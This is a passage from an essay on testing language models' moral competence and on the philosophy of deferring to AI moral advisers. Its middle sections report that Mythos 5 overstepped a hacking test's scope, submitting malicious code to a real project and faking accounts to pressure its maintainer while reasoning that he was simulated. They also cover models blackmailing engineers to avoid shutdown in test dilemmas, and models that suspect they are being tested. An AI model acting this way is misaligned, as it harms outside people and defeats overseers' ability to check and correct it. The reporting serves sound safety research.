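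This fault is the opposite of the bias towards "no", in which the verdict depends on something irrelevant. It also shows why consistency is not enough, since a model can most easily be consistent by ignoring the details. An adapted version of the earlier arithmetic shows that if two versions of a dilemma have opposite right answers and a model gives the same answer to both in a fraction *g* of cases, its average accuracy is at most 1 − *g*/2. The tester needs to know only that the right answers differ, not which answer is right for each version.

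The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well detect that the prisoners are guilty, and may not share GPT-4o-mini's faults. The studies are better evidence about testing than about current models, because all four models would have appeared excellent at moral judgment if tested only on the original scenarios.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues ask for a different kind of test. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense requires more than being able to explain a moral judgement, because a model could give a good explanation unrelated to how it reached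 that judgement.

The difference matters most for predicting what a model will say in new cases. Two assistants might both advise the user to tell her brother, one because keeping the secret would harm him and the other because published advice usually favours honesty. If someone then asked whether to reveal a frightened sister's address to a violent brother, the first assistant would advise against it, and the second might not. Haas and colleagues therefore think that testers need to establish competence to predict future behaviour and justify public trust. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision that calls for such evidence.

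People bring chatbots situations that no tester thought of, so a model's inner basis matters even if its answers are good across a wide range of test cases. Moral disagreement is a harder problem for the proposal. A model used around the world will have users with different moral views, as Haas and colleagues acknowledge, and such people disagree about which considerations are relevant as well as about verdicts. Some think a promise to one's mother matters in itself, while others think it matters only because breaking it would hurt her.

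Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose a lack of competence, with confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence. The altered scenarios about prisoners and beards could serve as an adversarial test. A tester might run a confirmatory test by varying how much the secret would harm the brother and seeing whether the advice changes accordingly. The paper is a plan for research and doesn't score any model.

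Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mostly check whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise the heavy use of prepackaged scenarios and propose to assess several dimensions of moral competence separately. Prepackaged scenarios contain the facts that matter and little else, whereas real users leave things out. The user with the will may not have mentioned that her mother was confused when her mother changed it. A good adviser would ask about this, but a test that supplies every relevant fact cannot show whether a model would ask.

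### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict

A model asked what its verdict is based on may give the wrong answer. If it states the verdict first, it then writes reasons to fit. If it reasons first, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but something else may have influenced both. For example, a model that tends to answer "no" could reject two opposite suggestions and give a sensible argument each time, without mentioning the form of the question.

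People don't reliably explain their own moral judgments either, as the trolley experiment with ChatGPT's advice showed. But a person's friends have usually seen how she behaves when the reasons she gives no longer apply. Testers can check a model's reasons in a similar way. If its stated reason for recommending telling the brother is that wills become public, they can ask again about a place where wills stay private. If the recommendation doesn't change, that reason was not decisive. Testers can also alter details that the explanation left out, and if the recommendation then changes, the explanation was incomplete.

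Evidence about recent models comes from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and it took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

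During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 cited this as a sign that the maintainer was fake in about 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

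Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues infer "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model produced the arguments partly because their conclusion was convenient. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and so reinforced reasoning that let it continue. If so, training a model to complete tasks could also make its reasons less trustworthy.

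The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a human outsider, and bad arguments are easier to find for a false conclusion than for a true one. Järviniemi and colleagues also call their evidence about training indirect. Still, the comparison between models supports their reading, and the case shows that a model can give detailed reasons for thinking something is morally permitted even when none of them justifies that conclusion.

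How much this matters depends on what the user wants to conclude. If she only wants to decide whether to tell her brother, she can assess the argument about probate herself, and it doesn't matter how the assistant produced it. But if she takes the quality of the argument as a sign that the assistant judges well, she is assuming that such arguments produce its verdicts. Using it to predict how the assistant will behave also assumes that the same considerations will guide its actions.

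### The gap between judgement and conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that last assumption. On long tasks, the full record becomes too long, so a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version, they either let the model continue the task in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the situation.

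With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the additions did not reduce how often it attacked. With 16 additions, it usually gave the correct answer when asked, yet it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it refrained in most runs but still attacked in 3 of 25.

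Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. They were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing its behaviour. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

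A model may fail to act on a judgement because it never makes that judgement during the task. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. Alternatively, the model may judge the case differently while working and decide that the target is simulated, so the gap is between two judgements rather than between a judgement and an act. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but say they would need details of the training to find out. On any of these explanations, a correct answer to a moral question was a poor guide to what the model did next.

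Most of these models would probably attack less often than they did in the experiment, because each run began in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned. In 100 other simulated security challenges, where no such attack was under way, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. All of these tests concerned hacking, and the researchers do not claim that the results extend to other work. An assistant that says it would be wrong to read the brother's private messages may well leave them alone while it sorts out the estate, but its answer is not much evidence that it will.

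### What carries over from alignment training

Training can bring judgement and conduct closer together. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) describe how Anthropic, where they work, tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI is about to be shut down and finds emails that would let it blackmail the engineer responsible. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

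The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI thinking about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

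Training a model to advise people well also changed how it acted when it had an incentive to misbehave. This is good evidence that moral advice and conduct are connected, but a model that gives good advice may still behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations itself, so it could give this advice before the training that stopped it from blackmailing people. It revised its answers using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (a statement of how Claude should act and why). This revision was essential, because without it the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of tests.

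Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail score alone would have made the two models look equally good.

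In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained them on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could come to hold different values, depending on the documents. A user who sees only answers that resemble the training examples therefore cannot tell which of these values a model has.

Kutasov and colleagues systematically tested only smaller Claude models, and they say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do great harm. Anthropic had used the paper's training methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5, released a month after the paper, presumably had similar training. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows what the model would have done without it, but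 it did not generalize well enough to prevent the attack.

### How far evidence can rule out bad conduct

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is low. The argument combines experience with earlier models, knowledge of their training, tests of their behaviour and safeguards that would limit the damage. The report considers it very unlikely that a model has severe faults that appear everywhere and that nobody has noticed, but it is more cautious about faults that appear only in certain situations. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that such faults may be harder to find than Anthropic expects and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

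METR, an independent evaluator, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

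Evidence that a model cannot do much harm offers little support for moral trust. A person locked in an empty room is unlikely to rob a bank, but that is not evidence of her honesty, and it stops being reassuring when someone opens the door. Evidence of a model's limits likewise loses its value as the model becomes more capable, whereas evidence of good intentions might not.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The review concerns catastrophes, and a model that will never cause one may still give the user unfair advice about her brother.

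A more general obstacle, described in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to do well on those tests. The contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score and its behaviour elsewhere shows that the second can happen.

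### What good evidence does support

A model's moral answers can still be useful. If an assistant gives the same verdict however a question is worded, it could be highly accurate. If it also changes its verdict when an important fact changes, and correctly judges the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, it is evidently responding to the moral content of the question. This is evidence that it judges similar cases well. The evidence is weaker for cases where thoughtful people disagree, because a model can be consistent and attentive to detail but still give too little weight to promises, for example. The same is true of a thoughtful friend, whose advice people still reasonably take seriously.

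Good reasons support an answer even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached it, just as a valid proof is still valid if a liar wrote it down. When the assistant says that the brother can read the will after probate, it gives the user a reason that she can check and may have overlooked. If it is true and matters as much as the assistant suggests, she has a stronger case for telling him. The support is incomplete, because the assistant may have left out an equally good reason for silence, but she can benefit from the argument without trusting the assistant's character.

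Audits can support the claim that a model will act well, within limits that can be calculated. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fraction *p* of situations of a given kind, and an auditor observes it in *n* such situations, chosen independently. The chance of seeing no bad behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/n. If the auditor sees no bad behaviour in 300 tests, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

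Järviniemi and colleagues ran 300 tests of Opus 5.5 in their simulated security challenges, and it never tried to deliver malicious code. This result is encouraging, and it is much better evidence about the model's conduct than any number of correct answers about whether hacking is wrong. But the tests used 100 scenarios three times each, so they were not fully independent. If each scenario counts only once, the upper limit on how often the model would try to deliver malicious code is nearer 3%. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere, which is doubtful because this model often suspects it is being tested. The result also covers only situations like those in the audit, so a much smaller audit of assistants that handle family letters would be more informative for the user with the will than another thousand security challenges.

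## Whether a reliable moral adviser should be deferred to

Suppose auditors had somehow tested the assistant on thousands of family dilemmas and found that it judged them correctly far more often than its users did. The user with the will could then believe that she ought to tell her brother simply because the assistant said so. This would be moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgement because a source gave it rather than because one has weighed the reasons. Many philosophers think something would be wrong with this even if the assistant were right.

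Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Few people mind depending on Google Maps to find a restaurant, but something seems wrong with a person who believes that eating meat is wrong solely because Google Morals gave that answer. Landes and colleagues make a similar contrast with physics. People who hear from a prominent physicist that matter has more than four phases believe it without checking, and nobody finds this odd.

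One explanation for the dislike of moral deference would be that there are no moral truths for an expert to know. Hills (2013) replies in *Moral Testimony* that someone who thought this should stop making moral judgements altogether, but people who dislike deference want to make up their own minds. Reisner and Van Weelden also point out that some critics of deference accept that there are moral truths and that people can identify moral experts.

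Howell separates three kinds of deference, which differ in how troubling they seem:

- In empirical deference, a person takes someone's word for the facts behind a moral question. The user does this if she believes the assistant about probate, and it seems unproblematic.
- In derivative deference, the adviser applies values that the person already holds. She might value both honesty and her mother's wishes, and ask which matters more here. This is somewhat troubling, especially if she doesn't know how the adviser reached its answer.
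- In foundational deference, she adopts a value she did not have before, such as that promises matter in themselves. Howell finds this the most troubling.

### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Hills argues that deference can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. Someone who understands why she should tell her brother can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. People develop these abilities through practice, as they learn to ride a bicycle, so a one-line answer will rarely provide them. If the user just took the assistant's verdict, she might be just as unsure what to do when an aunt asked her to keep a different secret.

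Understanding also affects how much credit an action deserves. Immanuel Kant held that giving correct change has moral worth when a shopkeeper does it from duty, but not when he does it from self-interest. Hills considers a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, so on this view his action also lacks moral worth.

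Howell thinks this confuses how someone learned a moral fact with why she acts on it. A girl may learn from her priest that lying is wrong and then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. This is a fair point about her motive, but Hills could answer that the girl still doesn't know why lying is wrong.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) offers a different reply. It accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best. It argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but that people would not necessarily understand more if they ignored a reliable source. A student who looks up an answer at the back of a maths book can still work out the proof, though she may not bother. *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* argues that deference strongly disposes people not to try to acquire the sensitivity to moral reasons that they lack. This is partly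 a psychological claim, and it is probably truer of some people than of others.

Howell also doubts that understanding is the only thing missing. Howell's character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals whether causing needless pain is bad. Once he has the answer, he can explain and defend his conclusions at length. Another character, Ursula, can hardly explain anything, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Ursula seems the better person, although Urkel does better on Hills's six abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that these abilities leave out the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone whose family once kept a secret from her may have a better understanding of what silence would do to the brother than someone who can list the arguments.

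### Effects on character

Howell's own explanation is that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous person reliably gives when she should, feels glad to give, and believes that giving is right, and these dispositions support one another. Someone who learns from an app that she should give to the needy may acquire the belief without the feeling or the wish to act. Howell compares her to a person who believes an expert who says that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, although the music doesn't move him. Such indifference is a little odd when it concerns opera, but disturbing when it concerns suffering. Needing to ask can also reveal an existing fault, because most people know without asking that suffering is bad.

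On this account, the fault lies in the person, not in the act of deferring. Howell accepts that people should often defer, since otherwise they may do something impermissible. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, likewise holds that relying on others' moral testimony is bad *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh. Crisp argues from the role of knowledge and understanding in virtue, and adds that someone who relies on testimony may also lack full autonomy.

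Hills answers that beliefs formed in other ways can be just as isolated. A person may "just see" that helping the needy is right and still not care much, while a belief taken on trust may fit well with everything else she thinks. This answer suits the user with the will, who presumably already loves her mother and brother. If the assistant tells her to speak to him, its verdict will connect with feelings she has had for years. Howell's account is more convincing for foundational deference, where the person has no such feelings.

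Fileva (*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, 2022) argues that the objections to moral deference based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail, but that a moderate objection succeeds. Landes and colleagues say Fileva is concerned with what people contribute to their wider moral community. If everyone took their moral views from the same adviser, there would be fewer independent judgements to reveal its mistakes, which would be a loss even if no individual's character suffered.

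### Whether anyone can identify a moral expert

Sarah McGrath argues that the problem lies in choosing an adviser. People can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but they have no comparable access to moral facts. To find out how often someone answers hard moral questions correctly, they would have to answer the questions themselves. It therefore seems that they either cannot establish that an adviser is reliable or do not need one.

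Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) objects that this argument would undermine self-reliance too, since a person has no independent check on her own moral judgement either. People also trust one another's eyesight and arithmetic, although they can test these only with their own. Hills adds that an adviser doesn't need to be right about everything, only to have the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand.

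Howell suggests testing an adviser on questions one can already answer, then deferring to that adviser on others. This assumes that success on familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones. The assumption is reasonable for a wise person but less so for a language model, because some models matched human ratings almost perfectly on familiar scenarios and then missed changes that reversed the scenarios' meaning.

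*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation for the suspicion of moral deference, comparing it with deference to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. Deferring to a peer is suspicious on any subject, which may explain why people hesitate to take a neighbour's word on whether eating meat is wrong.

Both accounts have more trouble explaining the unease about Google Morals, which remains even when people imagine knowing that the app is reliable. Howell also observes that deference seems worst on questions that almost nobody disputes, such as whether torturing people for fun is wrong. Reliable advisers on that question are easy to find, so the difficulty of finding one can't explain the unease.

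### When deferring is the responsible choice

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference with a story about war. Whenever a new conflict breaks out, the narrator at first thinks his country is justified, and within weeks he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon condemns each war from the start. When another war begins, the narrator again thinks it justified, Alon again disagrees, and the narrator has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch thinks he should vote as Alon advises, because there is a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. Deferring to an expert can therefore be admirable, and even morally required.

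The story covers fewer cases than the principle. The narrator knows that Alon is reliable because his own later judgement always agrees with Alon's, so he may be deferring only to someone who stays calm when the narrator does not. That is a good reason to defer to Alon, but it doesn't show that the narrator should defer to an expert whose views he would never come to share.

The principle is persuasive when the adviser really is more accurate. Suppose that the user is right about yes-or-no family dilemmas 70% of the time and the adviser 95%, and that their errors are independent. The adviser alone is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, and she alone is right in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%. They therefore disagree in 32% of cases, and the adviser is right in about 89% of those (28.5/32). If she overruled it to exercise her own moral understanding, her brother would suffer much of the harm from her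 mistakes.

But other things are often unequal. If she keeps quiet now, she can still tell her brother later, but she can't take it back once she has told him. If telling him wrongly would be ten times as bad as wrongly keeping quiet, the expected harm of telling him is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, compared with 0.89 × 1 = 0.89 for silence, so she could believe the adviser and still have reason to wait.

Enoch also explains why deference seems fishy even when it is justified. Moral emotions are usually about particular things, such as an animal's pain, rather than the bare fact that something is wrong. A person who stops eating meat because an expert condemned it may have nothing more specific to feel bad about. Enoch finds the same unease about any evidence that indicates an act is wrong without revealing why. This fits the case of the will, since the brother might prefer his sister to tell him out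 of concern for him rather than because an app had said it was right.

Sliwa goes further and denies that there is any special problem with moral testimony, setting the unusual examples that seem to show one beside ordinary ones. In one ordinary example, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They know they would benefit from a "yes", so they don't trust their own judgement. In another, a girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate, so she asks someone who is not involved. Some people may also be better at recognising unfairness, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays because they have seen more of them.

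Sliwa explains what goes wrong in the troubling cases. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is badly flawed, but the flaw is his ignorance, and phoning is the best thing he can do about it. A woman who gives up meat on a friend's word relies on one opinion about a question that divides thoughtful people, which is as unwise as trusting one art expert about whether a painting is a Monet when equally distinguished experts disagree. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame someone else if things go badly.

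Asking for moral advice can be praiseworthy. Someone who wants to do right and knows that her friend is a better judge has a good moral reason to ask, and Sliwa thinks she would deserve blame if she did not. Worrying that she will get less moral credit for her action seems as strange as worrying about how much credit a weak swimmer deserves for calling a friend to rescue a child.

Hills accepts that Sliwa's factors explain some of the unease but doubts that they explain all of it. Google Morals supports that doubt, since disagreement among experts would not matter if people knew that the app was right. But Hills also thinks that some people should develop their moral understanding and others would do better to follow good instructions, just as a temperate person has one glass of wine but someone who can't stop at one should not try to copy her. Most of these philosophers agree that people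 should sometimes defer, but disagree about whether people lose anything by deferring, and how much.

### Proposals for artificial moral advisors

Landes and colleagues describe proposals for artificial moral advisors, AI systems that recommend what someone morally ought to do. At one extreme, a machine would take over moral decisions completely. More modest designs would correct a user's biases or discuss moral questions with her.

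Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser built on the user's own values. In Howell's terms, following it would be derivative deference, the less troubling kind, because its verdicts should fit her existing beliefs and feelings. Such an adviser also makes McGrath's problem easier, since a user can more easily check whether advice reflects her values than whether it is correct. But her values may be bad. If she thought daughters deserved less than sons, a faithful adviser would help her act on that belief more consistently. She might also be unable to explain its verdicts, so Hills's objection would remain.

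Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that engages its user in Socratic dialogue, questioning her views so that she can improve them. The assistant need not share her values or give her a conclusion. But its success depends on what she can work out with its help, so it offers less to someone whose judgement is poor or who has to decide quickly, such as the man beside the lake, who needs an instruction.

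Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applies most to advisors that supply verdicts. If moral judgement is a skill, people who stop practising it will get worse at it, much as drivers who always follow a satnav may forget how to find their way. Sliwa's comparison with X-rays partly supports this worry. A trainee who asks her supervisor about the difficult images will probably improve, but not if she forwards every image without looking at it.

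The loss would matter even if the adviser never made a mistake. Howell notes that a person who takes every moral question to an app must first recognise which questions are moral, which takes considerable moral sensitivity. A user whose sensitivity had decayed might never think to ask whether she should tell her brother. Moral deskilling could therefore make people worse at deferring as well as at judging for themselves.

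Landes and colleagues add that deference is especially inappropriate when the adviser is a language model, because it produces statistically likely text without any commitment to truth. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model is reliable, but a weaker objection to deferring to one known to be reliable. People can rely on a thermometer even though it has no commitment to truth either.

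### Three ways to use an adviser about the will

The user could accept the assistant's verdict and tell her brother the secret. The objections from understanding and character then apply in full. If her mother asks why she broke the confidence, she can say only that the assistant told her to, and she has learned little that would help with the next secret. If she makes a habit of deferring, Vallor's worry applies too. She also depends entirely on having chosen a reliable adviser, which is the problem McGrath raises. But the will favours her, so she has a selfish interest in avoiding a quarrel over it and good reason to distrust her own arguments for silence. Enoch's and Sliwa's defences of deference are strongest here.

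She could instead ask for the assistant's reasons and weigh them. She could check its claim about probate and ask herself whether its claim about secrets is true of her own family. If she then decided to tell him, she could explain why, and her decision would no longer depend on the assistant's expertise. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, so she could gain understanding, and not just a verdict, from hearing someone else's reasons.

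Weighing the assistant's reasons, unlike simply deferring, gives her bias another chance to affect the decision. Sliwa warns that someone who reflects further on unwelcome advice may rationalise it away. Weighing also exercises only part of her moral skill, since the assistant has already selected which considerations to mention. She can reduce the risk of bias by combining weighing with deference, which Landes and colleagues call partial deference. If she rejects the assistant's reasons but knows that it is usually right, its disagreement is evidence that she has missed something.

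Finally, she could let the assistant question her. It might ask why her mother wants secrecy, what exactly she promised, and whether she would want to know if the will had favoured her brother. To answer, she has to explain her reasons in her own words and apply them to a similar case, and both are among the abilities Hills describes. Vallor's worry is weakest here because the daughter does most of the reasoning herself, and any conclusion she reaches is likely to fit her other beliefs and feelings.

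Enoch's argument now counts against her choice. If the assistant could have told her the right answer, she has exposed her brother to a greater risk of being wronged in order to reach her own conclusion. The questions also influence her, since "What did you promise?" and "How would he feel?" direct her attention to different considerations. Some trust in the questioner may be unavoidable. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that even deliberating well with others can require limited moral deference. She may have to accept that a consideration matters before she fully sees why.

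She does not have to decide that day, so she could answer the questions first, then weigh the assistant's reasons, and ask for its verdict last. If the verdict matched her own, she would have a reliable second opinion as well as reasons she understood. If the verdicts differed, she would still have to choose between them, but she would know which considerations to revisit before she spoke to her brother.

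## Measuring misplaced trust and reducing it

People can misplace their trust in an assistant by trusting it too much or too little, or by trusting it for reasons unrelated to how good it is. The user with the will could make either mistake without noticing. Researchers can detect both mistakes fairly well for questions with known answers. Moral advice requires different measures, and few of the proposed remedies have direct evidence that they work for it.

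### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust means trusting a system less than its capabilities justify, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped.

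Differences in trust between systems should also roughly match differences in their quality, which Lee and See call resolution. Trust should be specific too, meaning that users decide how much to trust each of a system's functions separately and adjust when circumstances change. For example, a user might rely heavily on an assistant for tax questions and hardly at all for family matters.

This definition compares trust with capability, but moral trust concerns more than capability. Lee and See also treat a system's purpose as a basis for trust, and link purpose to benevolence. Calibrated moral trust would match how ethical and sincere the system is in the given case.

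In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep to some "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. They call trust warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the models she trusts may often be good. But she would trust the model just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same, so her trust is unwarranted.

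They propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system really better or worse, for example by handicapping it.
3. Measure their trust again. The amount of change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

Landes and colleagues' experiment with AdviceAI comes close to this test. Absurd advice lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on their moral judgements. That influence may have been harmless here, because the last piece of advice was sensible whether or not the earlier advice had been absurd.

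### Counting both errors

When the right answers are known, a researcher can sort every piece of advice into a table with four cells.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | *a* (correct acceptance) | *b* (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | *c* (overreliance) | *d* (correct rejection) |

The two error rates are

overreliance = c / (c + d)

underreliance = b / (a + b).

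Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The user rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance is 5%, and accepts 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance is 80%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so she ends with 76 + 4 = 80 right answers, the same number she would have had if she had accepted every answer.

She does better than she would by accepting every answer only if *d* is larger than *b*, meaning that she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. A more suspicious user who rejected all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones would also end with 80 right, but with no overreliance and 25% underreliance. Both users get the same final score, although the first needs to be more critical and the second less.

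The table still leaves out what the user thought before getting the advice. If she already meant to tell her brother, the assistant may not have influenced her decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method that records the user's answer before and after the advice. Overreliance then means abandoning a correct answer to follow wrong advice, and underreliance means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice.

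Even this version of the measure does not capture how carefully the user decided. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome-based measures do not separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". A user who checks the rules on probate and one who never looks into the subject again can be counted in the same cell.

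Underreliance can be a bigger problem than overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. It reports underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%, and recommends that designers concentrate on reducing underreliance.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

The table needs a right answer for each question, which moral advice usually lacks. A researcher can still measure how far advice moves someone. One common measure, the weight of advice, is

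(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a person starts at −20 on a moral scale, reads advice at 40 and ends at 10, they have moved 30 of the 60 points toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. This measures the advice's influence but does not show whether that influence was excessive.

Researchers can learn more by giving opposite advice to people who face the same dilemma. Suppose they randomly assign people to two groups, advising one to tell the brother and the other to keep quiet, and 70% of the first group and 60% of the second end up agreeing with the advice. If exactly one verdict is right, one group received right advice and the other wrong advice. At least 60% of each group agreed with the advice and at least 30% disagreed, so overreliance is at least 60% and underreliance at least 30%. Inconsistent verdicts limit a model's accuracy by similar reasoning,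 and both arguments fail if both courses are permissible. The overreliance figure also includes people who already held the view, so researchers should record people's answers before giving advice as well.

Another approach is to plant errors in the AI's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) suggests doing this in controlled studies and recording whether users check what they read. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations sometimes give staff deliberately worse AI advice to see whether they notice. In the example of the will, a tester could insert a false statement about probate, or a premise that contradicts what the user said. If she is reading critically, she should be less likely to accept the advice. However, this measures attention to facts and logic, and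 a person can pass while giving her brother's interests too little weight.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by what happens to the user. By this definition, a user over-relies if she follows the model and does not achieve the outcome she wanted, and under-relies if she ignores it and misses an outcome she could have achieved only by following it. Researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

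This works for career advice but is a poor standard for moral advice. If the user wants a quiet life and the money, and the assistant helps her get both by recommending silence, she has achieved her goal but may still have wronged her brother. A better follow-up would include him. It could also test whether she can explain her decision in her own words some weeks later, which would at least show whether she understood the advice or only obeyed it.

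### Missing feedback, other domains and lack of time

People can hardly match their trust to a system's merit if they never learn of its mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, a chatbot's record made almost no difference to how often people followed it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone war classified ambiguous images as showing enemies or civilians, and could change their minds after hearing from an AI agent that, unknown to them, answered at random.

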